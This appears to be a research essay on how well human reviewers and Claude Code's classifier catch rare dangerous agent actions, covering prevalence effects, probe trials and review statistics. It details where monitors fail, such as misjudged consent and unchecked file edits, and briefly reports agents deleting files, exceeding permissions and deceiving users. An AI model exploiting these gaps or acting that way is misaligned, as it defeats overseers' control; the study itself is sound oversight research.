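Randomization protects averages over many overseers, but it does not correct the answer of one owner who approves a deletion because the previous request was worse. With a single owner, four check questions are far too few to detect a change in scale, so the developer has to rely on what other people's answers show about the task. If one answer will become a permanent rule, the developer could ask the question again on another day, after different questions, before the assistant uses the answer.

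## How well people catch rare harmful actions

A person who reviews an agent's actions could approve every request and nearly always be right, but it is hard to notice the one request in hundreds or thousands that would do serious harm. Psychologists have long studied similar work, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage or for tumors in mammograms.

### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern researchers call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists later studies that found the same pattern with letters, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

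Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were positive, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital's radiologists had missed. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap, but radiologists would probably try harder when they believed the patients were real.

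How often each kind of target appears also affects how well people catch it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who often sees suspicious deletions may therefore stay alert to them but miss a rarer problem, such as a leaked password.

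### Why people miss rare targets

One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. Suppose an overseer forms an impression x of how suspicious each action looks. For harmless actions x averages 0, for harmful ones it averages d, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. If a share π of actions is harmful, the overseer minimizes expected loss by refusing whenever

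x > d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − π)/π × (cost of a needless refusal)/(cost of a missed harm)]

The table applies this rule with d = 2.5, so the overseer is equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones in every row.

| Situation | Threshold | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half harmful, both mistakes cost the same | 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 1% harmful, both mistakes cost the same | 3.09 | 72% | 0.1% |
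| 1% harmful, a missed harm costs 99 times as much | 1.25 | 11% | 11% |

An overseer who only wants to maximize accuracy should let most of the rare harmful actions through, but one who also considers the damage they cause should keep the lower threshold for refusing and accept many needless refusals.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose substantially, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. This pattern did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the literature may exaggerate the effect. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

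Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and linked most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention. Some misses happen because people press the wrong button. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that letting people correct their last answer removes these errors in easy searches but doesn't eliminate the prevalence effect in difficult ones. An "Are you sure?" button would probably have the same limitation.

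### Planted cases and feedback

Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved detection of rare targets. That remedy interrupted the search with bursts of images in which targets were common, and told people after each of those images whether they had been right. In one version, people searched 1,000 images with targets in 2% of them, and ten bursts of 40 images with targets in half. They missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but raised more false alarms.

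Airports spread planted cases throughout the day instead. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a fictitious weapon to the image of a real bag, and screeners who spot it then learn that it was a test. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler version in which students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. Adding 50 displays with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones took up a quarter of the students' effort and modestly raised the share of ordinary targets they found, from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms.

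The gain also depended on which targets the researchers planted. In another experiment, every planted target was the same letter, and people got no better at finding the other target letter. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the targets planted most often. Planting deletions might therefore teach overseers to look for deletions without helping them detect data leaks. Becker and colleagues leave open whether more varied examples would help people detect a whole category of danger.

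Chen and Howe tested whether planting targets helps more than adding a second reader when the total workload is the same. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets with planting than with double reading, but they probably also raised more false alarms. Two experiments gave no convincing evidence that planting made people better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. A developer might still accept this tradeoff, because a false alarm about an agent's action can do much less harm than a missed catastrophe.

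Feedback can help or hurt depending on which cases it covers. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right made the threshold shift larger, probably because nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there. Feedback only on planted cases draws attention to targets. Becker and colleagues found that planted cases helped even without feedback, by making targets seem more common. Adding feedback extended the benefit to the target letter they planted less often. Ordinary approvals may resemble feedback on every case, because each time an overseer approves an action and nothing goes wrong, the next request looks a little safer.

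### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands when approving an AI agent's actions. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

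Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Claude Code's automated classifier, which decides whether to block each command, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the testers and the classifier seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

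Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. More of the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. If so, fatigue explains less of the decline than it appears to.

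Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and had an interest in the result. The codebase was artificial, so testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have recognized that the command was harmful but approved it because the damage didn't matter. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment, even though a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

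Anthropic reports no comparison with a group of reviewers who saw only a few selected prompts, which is the most important omission for someone with a limited labeling budget. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people inside AI companies who follow up on what AI monitors flag.

Other studies also suggest that people often overlook an agent's misbehavior. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 programmers worked with an agent that sometimes made hidden errors, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Asking overseers how sure they are may therefore be a poor way to find their mistakes.

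Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions using the classifier. "Serious" meant at least 7 on the 10-point scale, a range that includes deleting production data. This comparison comes closer to measuring catastrophe than a catch rate does, but users chose their own mode, another model graded the harm, and the percentages exclude unflagged sessions.

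### Why survey respondents did better

Fatigue changed people's answers little in most surveys, even over 30 choices in a row. The testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue can explain at most the further rise to 95%.

Errors in weighing the options can't explain this result, because under the logit model even a tired overseer almost never picks a far worse option. If the testers cared about the outcome, most of them must have approved the command without taking in what it would do.

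About 15% of answers to repeated survey questions failed to reflect the person's own preference. If all these errors came from random guessing between two options, people guessed on 30% of the questions and considered the other 70%. If every tester who understood the dangerous command refused it, only 13.6% of testers understood it. Both calculations are crude, but the gap between 70% and 13.6% is too large to come from ordinary noise.

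Permission prompts reward answering by habit more than survey questions do. Answering a survey question is the respondent's whole job, and always picking the left-hand option gives no useful result. A permission prompt interrupts other work, and pressing "yes" lets the person get back to it. "Yes" is also the correct answer almost every time, so the habit does no harm until the person approves a rare harmful action.

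Inattention does more damage in oversight than in surveys. A survey respondent who stops reading and guesses still picks the option they prefer about half the time, and analysts can average out the noise, but an overseer who stops reading and keeps pressing "yes" approves every harmful action. So even if surveys show that people can give usable answers about their values for half an hour or more, the same people might be poor at catching a rare, disastrous action.

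### What approval records can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show how well people catch rare harmful actions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts should be refused. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the prompts, but so would someone who refused 30 at random and caught only about one of the bad ones. Users also aren't prompted about every action. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had saved a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or similar script, which can do almost anything, so some of the most dangerous actions never reached the user for approval.

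A plan sets out several steps before the agent has done any work, so a user may also reject it because they want another approach, even if nothing in it is dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plan approvals give people some of the richest information, while most prompts for single commands show only the raw command on one line.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the information shown to reviewers. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier step. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests,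 half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

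Adding the exact details, the user's instructions and a full log cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%, so content clearly matters here. It is uncertain whether the last display is better than the full log, since the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of showing an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

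Attention also matters. Even with the short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's test, although many of the dangers in their study were harder to see. The volunteers made only 12 decisions, had no other task, and saw unsafe requests half the time. The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each cause contributed.

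*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do, so a few reports involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. If so, a system that treated approvals as preferences would learn to repeat actions that nobody had examined.

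### The filter that replaces most approvals

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains the classifier behind these comparisons. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder skip it, as do commands covered by a user's narrower saved rules. For everything else, it works in two stages:

1. A fast check gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
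2. If the fast check flags the action, the same model reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might otherwise persuade it to allow something harmful.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
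|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterward. Dangerous actions that no one noticed are missing from the sample, and the filter might do better or worse on those.

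In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

A filter like this could also make human review easier. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage would flag about 858 actions, about 1% of them dangerous. Both stages together would block about 48, about 17% of them dangerous. An overseer who reviewed only those 48 would never see about two of the dangerous actions, but would encounter harmful actions far more often than one who reviewed everything, and the laboratory work suggests that this would improve detection.

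Claude Code doesn't normally send blocked actions to a person. It tells the agent to find a safer way, and returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the run. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, three independent mistakes in a row would be extremely rare, so three straight blocks suggest that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the filter is systematically wrong about the task. A dangerous action can still get through before the limit is reached. If an agent makes three dangerous attempts and each has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43%.

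The filter's performance also depends heavily on how clearly the user has set limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and 81% of the actions it should have stopped got through, partly because file edits skip the check. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the automatic checkers in three coding agents approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside the user's permission. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, such as a rule against deleting other people's files.

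When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of those actions and also blocked fewer permitted ones. The agents then proposed no forbidden actions in 384 repeated tasks. The added rules matched the answer key exactly, which real instructions rarely do. Even so, a question that obtains the rule seems likely to prevent more harm here than asking a person or a model about each action.

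The filter was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its experiment gives little reason to trust such reviews unless people pay much closer attention when they see fewer prompts and have something to lose.

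### What missed cases do to a clean record

The 3/n bound on a failure rate assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful case. Suppose instead that they catch each one with probability s, independently. If a share p of cases is harmful, each review then finds harm with probability s × p instead of p, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

With perfect reviewers, 30,000 clean reviews show that at most 1 case in 10,000 is harmful. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of harmful cases, the same reviews show only that at most about 1 in 1,400 is harmful. To get back to 1 in 10,000, the developer needs 30,000/0.136, or about 220,000, clean reviews.

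| Chance of catching a harmful case | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 |
| 89% (the classifier in Anthropic's test) | 34,000 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 176,000 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 220,000 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 600,000 |

Careless review therefore uses up a labeling budget quickly. The last row is also optimistic, because people who review hundreds of thousands of routine cases might do worse than the testers did after 50.

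A developer can estimate s by planting harmful cases and counting how many the overseers catch. If they catch 20 of 100 planted cases and find three real ones, the best estimate is about 15 real ones in total. This works only if the planted cases are as easy to recognize as the real ones, which is hard to arrange for a kind of harm that nobody has seen.

The weakest assumption is that overseers' misses are independent. If they were, 21 overseers looking at the same action would have a 95% chance of catching a danger that each catches 13.6% of the time. But Chen and Howe recount that when one searcher misses a target, a second tends to miss it too. If some kind of harm looks harmless to every reviewer, s is zero for that kind, and even a million clean reviews would put no upper bound on how often it happens.
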